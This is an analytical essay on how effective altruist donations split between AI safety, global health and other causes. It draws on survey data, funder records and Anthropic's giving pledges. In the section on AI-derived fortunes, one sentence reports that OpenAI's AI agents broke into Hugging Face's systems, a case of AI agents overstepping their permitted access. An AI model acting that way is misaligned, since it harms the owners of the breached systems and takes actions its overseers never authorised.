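Moss and Schmiess found in *EA Survey 2020* that respondents to the same survey rated global poverty highest, with AI risk and research on comparing causes nearly tied for second. Global poverty also received the most money. But animal welfare received about one and a half times as much as the long-term and AI category, despite having a clearly lower average rating than AI risk.

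The gap looks wider when these donations are compared with stated priorities from the same year. When respondents had to choose one broad cause in 2019, 40.8% picked the long-term future, but only 18% of those who said where they gave that year had given anything to the two long-term recipients. Moss dislikes the forced-choice question, partly because the answers didn't closely match people's ratings of specific causes, so the 40.8% is a rough guide to how many favoured such work.

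Earlier surveys show the same pattern. In 2014, .impact and Charity Science found that 332 of 813 effective altruists supported work on AI risk, and 77 had donated to MIRI. By comparison, 579 supported work on global poverty, and 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation alone. That is about one MIRI donor for every four supporters of AI work, but more than one Against Malaria Foundation donor for every three supporters of poverty work. MIRI still had the fourth-largest number of donors of any charity, despite being a small research institute.

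In a write-up of cause preferences in the 2017 survey, McCormick reported that about 16% of respondents called AI the top priority, while 41% named poverty. AI was a top or near-top priority for 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% elsewhere. But among donors, only 10.9% of men and 1.6% of women had given to organisations working on the far future, the cause that received the least money. That survey, too, listed only two such organisations, which McCormick thought might partly explain the result. The survey also understated giving to global poverty, because it classed GiveWell as a cause-prioritisation organisation.

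For the 2018 donations, 749 people named recipients, more than in either neighbouring year. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that global poverty again received the most, at 39% of the money. Poverty led from at least the first survey to the last one that asked, but the size of its lead varied a lot, as expected when a few large donors answer one year and not the next.

Individuals gave less to AI charities than their stated priorities suggested, perhaps partly because there was little public advice about these charities. Some people also gave labour instead of money. Among respondents who gave nothing in 2018 and commented on their donations, about 8% said they were contributing in kind, for example by working at an EA organisation.

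### Do the more worried give more to AI?

The EA Survey asked the same people to rate causes and list their donations, so its data could be used to run the second test directly. But its main published results don't break down the recipients of donations by the cause each donor rated highest.

Such a breakdown would show how closely individuals' giving matches their priorities. If people who ranked AI first gave 50% of their donations to AI and everyone else gave 5%, priorities and giving would clearly be related, whatever the reason. If the two groups gave 15% and 12%, worry about AI would have very little to do with where individuals' money went, even if AI was rated highly overall. The totals above are compatible with both results.

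If the 429 people who named recipients favoured the long-term future as often as respondents had in 2019, about 175 of them did so. Only 78 people gave to MIRI or the Long-Term Future Fund, the two best-known places to fund work on risks to the long-term future. Even if all 78 were among the 175, more than half of the 175 gave to neither. This doesn't prove that most of them ignored their top cause, because some will have written in another AI group or supported the movement's own organisations instead.

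Other results show how much people gave but not where they gave it, so they do not answer the question. In the 2018 survey, neither income nor the amount people gave helped to predict which causes they preferred, so people who prioritised AI apparently did not give much more or much less than others. Those who chose climate change as their top cause gave substantially less than others, with a median of $358.

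The surveys could also have supported a small version of the third test, whether giving changes when beliefs change. Rethink Priorities used anonymised email addresses to match 441 people who answered in both 2019 and 2020, and found that they had given as much as they planned, with a correlation of 0.95 between planned and actual donations. The same matches could show whether people who raised their rating of AI then moved money towards it. Few respondents named recipients, so perhaps 100 of the 441 would be usable, and only some of those would have changed their minds within a year. That is too few for a precise answer, but it would be more direct evidence about ordinary donors than anything now available.

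Rethink Priorities stopped asking about individual charities after the 2020 survey, mainly to shorten the questionnaire and raise participation. It also dropped the question about how much people gave, which some respondents found sensitive, reasoning that other sources record the movement's total donations. Those sources don't link donations to donors' beliefs. These changes came just before AI drew level with global health in the survey's ratings. People who now defend EA by saying that its members mostly give to global health are relying on survey data that is at least six years old.

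One could repeat the analysis on the 2017 survey, whose raw responses are public and include both cause ratings and donations. However, the survey lists only two far-future organisations, so it is badly suited to measuring support for AI as a cause.

### People who have pledged

People who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge are a useful group to check because they take giving seriously. In 2017, according to McCormick, the sample's 476 pledgers gave in much the same way as everyone else, and global poverty was the most popular cause. The 2020 survey allows a closer comparison. Shares of money in the table exclude the "other" category.

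| 2019 donations | Pledgers who gave (of 187) | Others who gave (of 241) | Share of pledgers' money | Share of others' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 66% | 59% | 63% | 46% |
| Animal welfare | 34% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Long-term future and AI | 25% | 13% | 9% | 19% |
| Building the EA movement | 24% | 12% | 10% | 11% |

Pledgers were about twice as likely as others to give something to AI or the long-term future, but they gave these causes only half as large a share of their money. A single donor explains the difference in shares. The published standard errors imply that somebody who hadn't taken the pledge gave at least $145,000 to MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund or both. Without that person, non-pledgers' share falls to about 10% or less, close to the pledgers' 9%, and the share for the whole sample falls from 14% to about 9%.

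The more reliable finding is that pledgers spread their money more widely than other respondents. They were more likely to support each category, and the difference was statistically significant for all except global health. So the most committed donors were more open to funding AI work, but still gave most of their money to the global poor. Only a minority of pledgers, perhaps a fifth of Giving What We Can's members, completed the survey.

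### How few people supply the money

About 1.3% of donors, at most 26 people, gave 60% of all the money that respondents reported donating in 2019. The same percentage of donors had given 57% the year before. The six respondents who earned over $1 million gave 35% of the 2019 total. The median donation was $528. Someone who gave $10,000 was in the top tenth of donors but made almost no difference to the overall split.

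About 15% of those who described their careers were earning to give, meaning that they had chosen a well-paid job in order to donate more. They gave nearly half of the money donated by everyone who described their career. But their median donation was only about $2,000, partly because many were new to the movement.

The largest donors didn't favour AI in 2016, the only year for which anyone has published their choices. McCormick found that the 20 biggest donors gave the most to poverty charities, especially the Against Malaria Foundation, and that their giving resembled the whole sample's. This is weak evidence about today's large donors, because the field of AI safety was tiny in 2016 and some of the movement's richest supporters have made their money since.

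Ordinary donors together gave much less than the main institutional funder. Rethink Priorities roughly estimated that effective altruists who weren't billionaires gave $43.6 million a year, allowing for people who skipped the survey. Its second estimate was $78 million, with a range from $41 million to $140 million. If 14% of the $43.6 million went to AI and the long-term future, that was about $6 million. Coefficient Giving granted about ten times as much, $63 million, for AI risk in 2019. Individuals could have doubled or halved their support for AI without much effect on the movement's total.

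### The funders closest to the rationalists

Some rationalists have long focused their giving on AI, as critics suppose effective altruists do. *Where Some People Donated in 2017* collected donors' choices and their reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, gave to MIRI because he considered AI safety "the most important, urgent and under-funded cause". Others gave to GiveWell's recommended charities. Ben Kuhn put 80% of his donation into an account for later giving, because he thought most of the best organisations weren't short of cash, and sent 18% to GiveWell's top charities.

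The Survival and Flourishing Fund works on a much larger scale. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned publicly about existential risk from AI for more than a decade. It chooses grants through a procedure called the S-process, in which several "recommenders" study the applications. For each organisation, they estimate how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. Software then calculates how each recommender would spend a given budget, always putting the next dollar where that person thinks it would do the most good. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much weight each recommender gets, and can adjust the final amounts.

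Suppose a recommender thinks that an AI laboratory's first $200,000 would do 10 units of good per dollar and any further money only 4, while a policy group could use any amount at 6 units per dollar. With $500,000 to spend, the recommender would give $200,000 to the laboratory and $300,000 to the policy group. A second recommender might value neither and fund something else. An organisation can therefore win a grant because one recommender is enthusiastic, even if the others are unconvinced. The procedure leaves room for unusual causes and does not force the money towards AI.

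In 2025 the fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. About $29 million, or 86%, went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The remaining $2.3 million or so went to other areas, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics research. These figures are based on how the organisations' websites describe their work. Some organisations work in more than one area, but even the lowest estimate of AI's share is 82%.

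That share far exceeds the 23% that EA members wanted for AI in the late 2023 survey. It is also high for a fund concerned with humanity's survival. In 2025, AI received over 90% of the fund's spending on AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, whereas those members wanted it to receive three-fifths.

The fund apparently used to spread its money more widely, giving more to preventing nuclear war and to helping humanity survive disasters of any kind. Advances in AI probably caused much of the change, but some of it came from the grantees rather than the funders. Many organisations that the fund already supported have switched to AI in the last year or two, so a renewed grant to the same people can now count as AI money.

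Belief and allocation match about as closely here as they ever do. A donor who has long considered AI an existential danger pays for a fund that spends almost all its money on that danger. This is the pattern the second test is meant to detect, but it comes from one very rich man and the advisers he trusts, so we can't infer from it whether someone with an ordinary salary and the same fears would give the same way.

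The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million was less than 2% of the roughly $2 billion that EA organisations moved in 2025. If AI received a fifth of that total, the fund's AI grants were about 7% of the money for AI. Coefficient committed about 12 times as much to AI that year. GiveWell's 39 largest donors gave enough on average that three of them would nearly have matched the fund's AI grants. The description of effective altruists as donors who care about little except AI fits this fund fairly well, but the fund accounts for only a small share of their giving.

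Tallinn's giving has a larger effect on the estimate of what organisations other than Coefficient support. Moore's figures imply that these organisations moved about $100 million for catastrophic risks in 2025, about a third of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Excluding that fund and Coefficient, donors gave more than seven times as much through GiveWell as they gave through all other organisations to address AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks.

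### From the long-term future to transformative AI

Donors with less money than Tallinn could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two recipients counted in the 2020 survey. It was part of EA Funds, which lets donors choose a cause and leave the choice of grants to a fund's managers. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have decided to step back and close it rather than hand it over to a new team, because they believed donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended.

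EA Funds has launched the Transformative AI Fund with new full-time staff. The fund focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, including how to govern a world that already has human-level AI. It will also support forecasting and bringing people into the field, and will consider work on consequences of AI other than catastrophe, such as how people could flourish alongside it.

The new name describes the cause more plainly than the old one, and a longtermist worried mainly about pandemics will have to give to another fund. Because the new fund also covers the benefits of AI, a donation to it may come from someone who expects extinction or from someone who thinks AI will probably go well and wants its benefits to reach more people.

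## What changes the split: beliefs, fortunes or needs?

Changes in donors' wealth have affected how giving is split among causes at least as much as changes in their beliefs about AI. The strongest evidence that beliefs matter is Coefficient Giving's AI budget, which grew several-fold between 2024 and 2026 as the organisation's leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. But the largest earlier change in the split followed the rise and collapse of one cryptocurrency fortune. In 2025, donors outside Coefficient gave about as much to reducing catastrophic risks as in 2024, while their giving to other causes roughly doubled.

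### Ratings and spending since 2015

No single count of effective altruism (EA) money covers the whole period, so the last column below combines Todd's figures for 2019, Tyler Maule's 2022 edition of *Historical EA funding data*, and Moore's memo for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | How EA Survey respondents rated AI risk | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Far below global health | Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant |
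| 2019–20 | Below global health, nearly tied for second | 44% to global health, 10% to AI, 10% to biosecurity (2019) |
| 2022 | Almost level with global health | Projected: 54% to global health, 5% to animals, about $200 million to longtermist causes |
| 2024 | Level with global health | About 20% to global catastrophic risks (GCR) |
| 2025 | No published ratings | About 50% to global health, 30% to GCR |

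Small differences between rows mean little, because the compilers counted different things. Maule's *Total funding by cause area* estimated that the movement gave $263 million in 2020 and that 62% went to the largest cause, presumably global health. Todd's figure for global health in 2019 was 44%, and its share can't have risen 18 percentage points in a year. Todd had counted every grant in Open Philanthropy's database and added guesses for undocumented funders. Maule left out those guesses and Open Philanthropy's grants to "other" areas, such as criminal justice reform. Those grants made up about 20% of Open Philanthropy's giving.

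Global health's share of the money fell from nearly all in 2012 to about half in 2025, and AI's rating rose over much of the same period. We would expect this pattern if beliefs influenced where the money went.

The timing fits less well, because members' concern about AI rose for two years while the recorded money for it did not. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2024 respondents rated AI risk as highly as global health. Moore found that Coefficient's giving stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024, and that other donors' gifts through GiveWell stayed at about $200 million. A commenter on Rubens's 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that, after inflation, longtermist causes received 13% less in 2024 than in 2022, global health 9% less and animal welfare 23% less.

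### How late grants create false trends

That 13% fall may not be real either, because late publication makes totals for the most recent years look too small. Suppose a funder makes $300 million of AI grants every year and has published only half of that year's grants by November. Anyone compiling the figures each November would find $300 million for the previous year and $150 million for the current one, and would wrongly report that the funder's giving had halved.

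Rubens withdrew his finding of a steady decline for much the same reason. His corrected graph uses totals for 2024 and 2025 that include grants Coefficient had not yet published or never would, but for earlier years he had data only on published grants. Part of any jump after 2023 therefore comes from the change of method, and he warns readers not to compare the two periods.

The error also varies by cause. If Coefficient's database lacked up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, as one reader suspected, a count of published grants would have missed the increase that critics of the movement complained about.

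### The jump from 2024 to 2025

Moore reports that GCR's share of all money rose from about 20% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. Its share of money from outside Coefficient fell from about 20% to 10%. Multiplying these shares by Moore's totals gives the following amounts.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, all causes | 650 | 1,000 |
| Coefficient, GCR | about 130 | about 500 |
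| Everyone else, all causes | 540 | 980 |
| Everyone else, GCR | about 110 | about 100 |

Donors other than Coefficient gave roughly the same amount to catastrophic risks as before and put nearly all of their extra $440 million elsewhere, mostly into global health through GiveWell. Founders Pledge and the climate fundraiser Giving Green also grew. The increase in catastrophic risks' share of the whole network's giving came entirely from Coefficient.

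These dollar figures are rough because Moore rounded the shares heavily. If the 2024 shares are right only to the nearest 5%, Coefficient's GCR spending that year could have been from about $85 million to $175 million. Moore puts GCR's share at 30% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 when GiveWell is left out as well. If those shares are right only to the nearest 10%, the smaller organisations' GCR money could have fallen by $45 million or risen by almost $40 million.

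The disappearance of the "meta" category, which held about 20% of Coefficient's money in 2024, could matter even more. If all of that money belonged under GCR by the newer method, Coefficient gave about $260 million to GCR in 2024, and GCR's share of the whole network was already about 31%, so the share did not rise in 2025. Coefficient's spending on GCR would still have nearly doubled, and its technical AI safety grants, which don't depend on Moore's categories, more than tripled. Coefficient therefore gave much more to AI in 2025, but the movement's priorities may not have shifted by ten percentage points.

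Some new AI donors may also be counted in Coefficient's figures. Moore notes that the money Coefficient moved from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. Someone who gave directly to an AI safety fund in 2024 and through Coefficient in 2025 would appear to have moved from one group to the other.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly one of the movement's largest donors. His FTX Future Fund began making grants in 2022. By late August, according to a reader who broke down Maule's data, it had given $97 million to longtermist causes, compared with $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is slow to publish its grants, so the real gap was smaller. The Future Fund had also given $34 million to build the EA movement, more than all other funders combined had given for that purpose in the previous two years.

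Only about $20 million of the $97 million went to AI. Biosecurity got $30 million, and the rest went to causes such as economic growth, better ways of forming beliefs, and support for exceptionally talented people. The 76 AI grants ranged from $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model, to $50,000 for one person to do six months of safety research. Open Philanthropy's database filed many AI grants under "longtermism", including one for over $13 million, so the same reader mistakenly thought that FTX had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had.

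The clearest case of money and belief moving in opposite directions followed the collapse of FTX amid fraud in November 2022. Charities lost promised grants, and some had to return money they had already received. Longtermist funding shrank because a fortune had disappeared, while AI's rating in the EA Survey kept rising.

Belief still affected where the money went. Bankman-Fried funded pandemic research because he had accepted longtermist arguments, and another crypto billionaire might have spent the money on something unrelated. But he had accepted those arguments before he was rich. His wealth, not his beliefs, changed in 2021 and 2022, and that was enough to swing the movement's split towards the long-term future and back, even if nobody became more afraid of AI.

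### AI progress

AI giving rose mainly at Coefficient Giving, and two years later than we would expect if better AI models frightened donors into giving. In that case, many donors should also have given more at about the same time. Coefficient's leaders give shorter AI timelines as a reason for the increase, so a change in belief explains its AI spending better than FTX, aid cuts or chance. Its current call for founders of new AI safety organisations, *Project Tailwind*, opens with the claim that "the world is not ready for transformative AI".

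The delay may reflect the shortage of useful safety research to fund. According to Berger, that shortage had eased by early 2025, partly because AI models had improved. AI progress therefore affected giving partly by changing beliefs and partly by improving what the money could buy, and spending records don't show how much each contributed.

Some evidence suggests that the growth was specific to AI. Rubens did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants and found that AI received more than in the previous five years or so, while other catastrophic risks received about the same. A reader was surprised, because several well-known groups working on other risks had shrunk. Rubens replied that his figures covered only Open Philanthropy, so smaller funders could have cut back. Either way, a general rise in longtermism would have helped work on pandemics and nuclear war too.

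### The value of donors' shares

Coefficient could not have increased its giving much in 2025 if Good Ventures had not become richer. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explained that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders needed to reach to give their money away in their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy was looking harder for other donors. But Good Ventures' available assets rose by about half between the end of 2023 and late 2025, and Coefficient's giving also rose by about half from 2024 to 2025.

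A donor who became 50% richer but whose beliefs stayed the same might give 50% more to every cause. On the figures above, Coefficient's GCR giving would then have risen from $130 million in 2024 to $195 million. It actually rose to $500 million, so by this rough estimate wealth explains less than a fifth of the increase. If the 2024 figure was really $260 million, because of the meta grants, wealth explains a little over half. Changed beliefs and better opportunities have to account for the rest.

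In 2026 wealth has pushed the split toward global health. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, for bed nets. Coefficient provided $212 million and GiveWell $64 million for the Against Malaria Foundation's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The $4.5 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations also depends on what Moskovitz and Tuna can afford. Coefficient is also offering new health and wellbeing funds up to $50 million or more each, and will favour those that could later spend at least $100 million from other donors (Budiman, 2026, *Request for Proposals*).

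Coefficient's leaders are more worried about AI than they were in 2023, and they are also giving far more to fight malaria. That would be unexpected if fear of AI alone determined the split.

### The 2025 aid cuts

Total foreign aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and forecasters expect health aid in 2030 to be more than 25% below its 2024 level, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). The cuts took money from the kinds of programmes that GiveWell recommends. In 2025, GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient gave about $240 million more than in 2024.

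The timing fits, and the number of GiveWell's donors also recovered that year. But most of the additional money came from people giving at least $1 million, who may have been responding to the cuts, to a good year for their investments, or to GiveWell's fundraisers. Nobody has published their reasons. One of Moore's readers asked whether the new donors would stay. That would help show whether the cuts motivated them, since people who gave because of an emergency should give less once it fades from the news. Moore expects the upward trend to accelerate.

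Need explains this increase better than changing beliefs about AI, because growing fear of AI would be unlikely to lead people to give through GiveWell. The role of need is clearer in Coefficient's response to the cuts. In September 2026 it launched a $165 million fund with two other donors to help governments decide which aid-funded health programmes to keep as the money runs out. It plans at least $130 million in grants over three years, which is a large programme for global health but less than half of what it committed to AI in August 2026 alone.

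### Anthropic's money

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and staff have promised far more to charity than all the sums described so far. The table values each promise at the offering price of $83 a share, using the share counts and estimates collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the causes | When money could move |
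|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | The seven founders | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | The employees | Spring 2027 for most |
| Company match for employees | $46 billion | Depends on how the match follows employees' gifts | Spring 2027 or later |

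The largest pledge, from Anthropic's founders, is also the least secure. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, found that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients undecided. The founders could keep their pledges without giving up their say in the company, though, because each can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

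The value of the pledge depends heavily on the market. It was $37.8 billion in March, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and $79 billion in October at the last private share price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put it at $112 billion in November. The value nearly tripled in eight months, while the share the founders had promised stayed at 80%.

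The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, describes the fund as a wholly owned subsidiary that can give to non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic has named only one use for the fund, which is softening AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic also says that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, and that much of its AI safety research will stay inside the company. Its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share.

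About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation programme. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. The estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 shares, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate. The match is unusually generous, and other shareholders pay for it. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors the cost. If the match goes wherever the employee chooses, a long-serving engineer who favours shrimp welfare directs four shares to that cause for each one pledged.

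Little of this money can have affected the split so far. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring, and the founders face limits for up to a year. Much of the staff's money will probably sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Staff had one earlier chance to cash in, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers.

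### What would Anthropic's staff fund?

Nobody has published a survey of where Anthropic's employees give or intend to give. The available hints point to several charitable causes.

Anthropic has strong links to EA. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees who had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February, over twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but Dario Amodei's interest in effective charity began long before Anthropic. He wrote about his 2009 donation on GiveWell's blog, arguing that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's. Olson reports that a former White House official ridiculed that comment this autumn. Pollard writes that when Amodei and Jared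 Kaplan, another founder, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good.

When Amodei set out the 80% pledge in an essay in January, he connected it with the danger of inequality. He feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That is a worry about AI but not about extinction, and a donor motivated by it might fund cash payments to displaced workers.

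The best-documented gifts so far have gone to farm animals. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, cites an estimate by Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient's work on farm animals, that donors tied to the AI industry gave about $40 million to the cause in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than a quarter of what the whole EA network gave to animals in 2025. Bollard has an interest in reporting success, and his figure covers the whole industry, so Anthropic's share is unknown. After Bollard discussed factory farming on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast in August 2025, Patel offered to match $250,000 in donations, and listeners claimed all of it in under two days. The two also held dinners for employees at AI companies. The Information reports that charities for shrimp and wild animals are preparing for more donations.

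This money did move because people changed their minds, or at least because a podcast drew their attention to a neglected cause. Their new belief was about chickens, although the wealth came from AI.

Donation counts leave out the money that Anthropic employees give to politics. Transformer found that they had given $401,250 to four politicians who favour AI safety regulation. The company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic's charitable gifts look more conventional. It has promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

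### How much could arrive, and what would it do?

The most widely quoted estimate is that donors will give $37 billion a year. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) added three pools of assets at May 2026 valuations: the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI (about $220 billion), the Anthropic founders' pledges (about $90 billion) and the employees' donations (about $60 billion). Her estimate assumes that donors spend 10% of this $370 billion each year. If the companies double in value and donors spend 15%, annual giving would be over $100 billion.

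Ransohoff calls this napkin math for what donors would like to spend, and she doubts enough organisations exist to use the money. It also isn't all EA money, since almost 60% of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no particular reason to follow EA advice. Anthropic's founders and staff account for about $15 billion of the $37 billion a year. Repeating her calculation at Anthropic's offering price raises their share to about $18 billion, nine times what the whole EA network moved in 2025.

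Other donor advisers expect less. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement about the new money to earlier hopes about the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts the money will be less transformative than people think. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, though he thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually keep their promises.

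Even a small part of the money could greatly change the present split. Suppose a tenth of that $18 billion a year goes through EA organisations. If all of it went to catastrophic risks, their share of the network's money would rise from 30% to about 63%. If it all went to global health, the share for catastrophic risks would fall to about 16%. Either could happen without any existing donor changing their mind. The beliefs of a few hundred people at one company may soon affect the movement's spending more than anything the EA Survey measures.

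The prospect of more money has already affected decisions about giving. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities he supports, his own donations will do more good now than later. Coefficient applies similar reasoning to malaria on a much larger scale.

### AI shares for malaria nets

In October 2026, Coefficient made it standard practice to promise the Against Malaria Foundation any shares from its AI and biosecurity investments. It invests because some of the safety work it wants to support happens at for-profit companies, and shares let a funder recover some of the value its money creates. Immediately donating the shares removes most of the conflict of interest with its work on AI policy.

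The promise will make future counts of EA spending harder to interpret. Researchers would classify the original investment as AI safety and, five years later, the donated shares as global health. The money would have changed causes because of a conflict-of-interest rule, without anyone changing their view of malaria or AI.

It also gives a malaria charity a small stake in the success of AI companies. The foundation says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, and it has told its supporters it needs their donations as much as ever.

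### When the fortune comes from the danger

Many of the new donors got rich from the technology they fear. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being examined. Her example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood's $36 million grant came through Coefficient, whose money is still mostly from Facebook, so the example illustrates a future dependence more than a present one.

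For a donor worried only about AI, dependence on AI shares has an advantage. The money for safety will grow if AI advances quickly and the need increases, and shrink if AI stalls and there is less danger. Malaria charities get no such protection, because children need nets just as much after a stock market crash. The advantage also disappears if share prices collapse for financial reasons while the models stay dangerous.

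Conflicts of interest are a more serious worry. A donor whose giving depends on Anthropic's share price has a reason to avoid groups that want to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't prove that motive, since a funder might think a pause unworkable. But Karnofsky has himself observed that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, found that several other AI safety groups had published no policy on gifts from AI company staff.

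The link between wealth and AI will also make the third test of "drive" harder to run. Progress in AI simultaneously raises donors' fears, enlarges their fortunes and improves the research they can fund. If giving to AI safety doubles in 2027, any of the three could be the cause. A sharp fall in AI share prices would be more informative, as the collapse of FTX was, because it would show how much donors who fear AI give when they are no longer getting richer.

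## Why do people worried about AI still pay for bed nets?

Most people who pay for bed nets probably aren't the ones most worried about AI, so much of the puzzle comes from treating the movement as if everyone in it had the same priorities. Still, Coefficient Giving and some individuals do fund both, or fear AI and fund something else. For a large funder, the best explanation is that each extra dollar for AI work does less good as more money comes in, however important the work is. That doesn't explain the choices of someone with $500 to give, whose reasons are more often doubt, habit, feeling or a career already spent on AI.

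### Different people, different causes

Suppose that 35 of the movement's 100 members give everything to AI safety and the other 65 give everything to malaria charities. Many members would fear AI above all and most of the movement's money would buy bed nets, yet no member would have acted against their own beliefs. If this is the main explanation, we would expect individual donors to give mostly to one cause.

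People worried about AI do seem to pay for bed nets, and some may see no conflict in it. In the 2022 EA Survey, about a quarter of respondents gave their highest rating to both a longtermist and a near-term cause, so they could fund either and still be following their stated priorities. Most donors probably gave to just one cause, since the 429 people who named recipients in the 2020 survey supported an average of about 1.25 of the four main causes each. Nobody has published how worried the people who paid for nets were about AI, so some may still have been giving against their stated priorities.

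Outsiders hear more from some effective altruists than from others. Olvera, who discovered the movement through a book while she was a diplomat in West Africa, complains that many of its members aren't speaking up while politicians and the press attack the movement over AI.

Specialisation can't explain why Coefficient funds both causes, because the same couple supplies most of the money for each. Part of the reason is that nets came first. The Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient has supported it for 15 years, which is longer than Coefficient has worked on AI. Fearing AI doesn't make malaria less deadly, so its donors could add AI without dropping nets. But money spent on nets can't be spent on AI, so a funder that thinks AI is the bigger problem still needs a reason to keep funding nets.

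### How strong belief can produce a small share

Diminishing returns can give people worried about AI a reason to pay for bed nets. A hypothetical donor has $1 billion and only two options, nets and AI work. Every dollar spent on nets does 1 unit of good, however many nets other people buy. An extra dollar for AI work does 600/*x* units, where *x* is the total that everyone has spent on it, in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

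When total AI spending is $100 million, the next dollar does 6 units of good. At $300 million it does 2, and at $600 million it does 1, the same as a dollar spent on nets. If nobody else funds AI work, the donor therefore puts $600 million into AI and the remaining $400 million into nets. Each doubling of AI spending does the same amount of good, about 416 million units. The doubling from $300 million to $600 million costs $300 million, which would do only 300 million units of good if spent on nets. The next doubling costs $600 million, which would do more good if spent on nets.

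Now suppose the donor decides that AI work is twice as valuable, so that an extra dollar does 1,200/*x* units. Even the last of the donor's billion dollars would do 1.2 units in AI, so the donor gives all of it to AI and none to nets.

How much a donor gives to AI work depends on how much other funders give, because their money uses up the best opportunities. The donor adds to AI spending only until another dollar would do as much good if spent on bed nets.

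| Value of an extra dollar for AI | Others' AI spending, $ million | Donor's AI gift, $ million | Donor's gift for nets, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600/*x* | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 600/*x* | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| 600/*x* | 550 | 50 | 950 |
| 1,200/*x* | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,200/*x* | 550 | 650 | 350 |
| 1,200/*x* | 1,100 | 100 | 900 |

The donor in the last row values AI work twice as highly as the donor in the first row but gives a sixth as much to it, so the strength of a donor's belief in AI work can't be inferred from the donor's shares alone. A change in that belief is easier to detect. When others are spending $550 million, a donor who doubles their estimate of the value of AI work raises their gift from $50 million to $650 million.

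Actual giving fits this account only loosely. When Coefficient spent much more on catastrophic risks in 2025, other funders gave about as much to them as before, not less as in the example. Coefficient also supplies most of the AI money, so other funders' giving can't explain how it splits its own. Its reason has to be that each extra dollar it gives to a cause does less good than the one before.

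How strongly a donor should react to new evidence about AI also depends on how fast returns fall. Karnofsky's old guess, that ten times the money does about twice the good, implies that returns fall more slowly than 600/*x*. On his guess, doubling the estimated value of AI work multiplies the amount worth spending on it by about 2.7 rather than 2.

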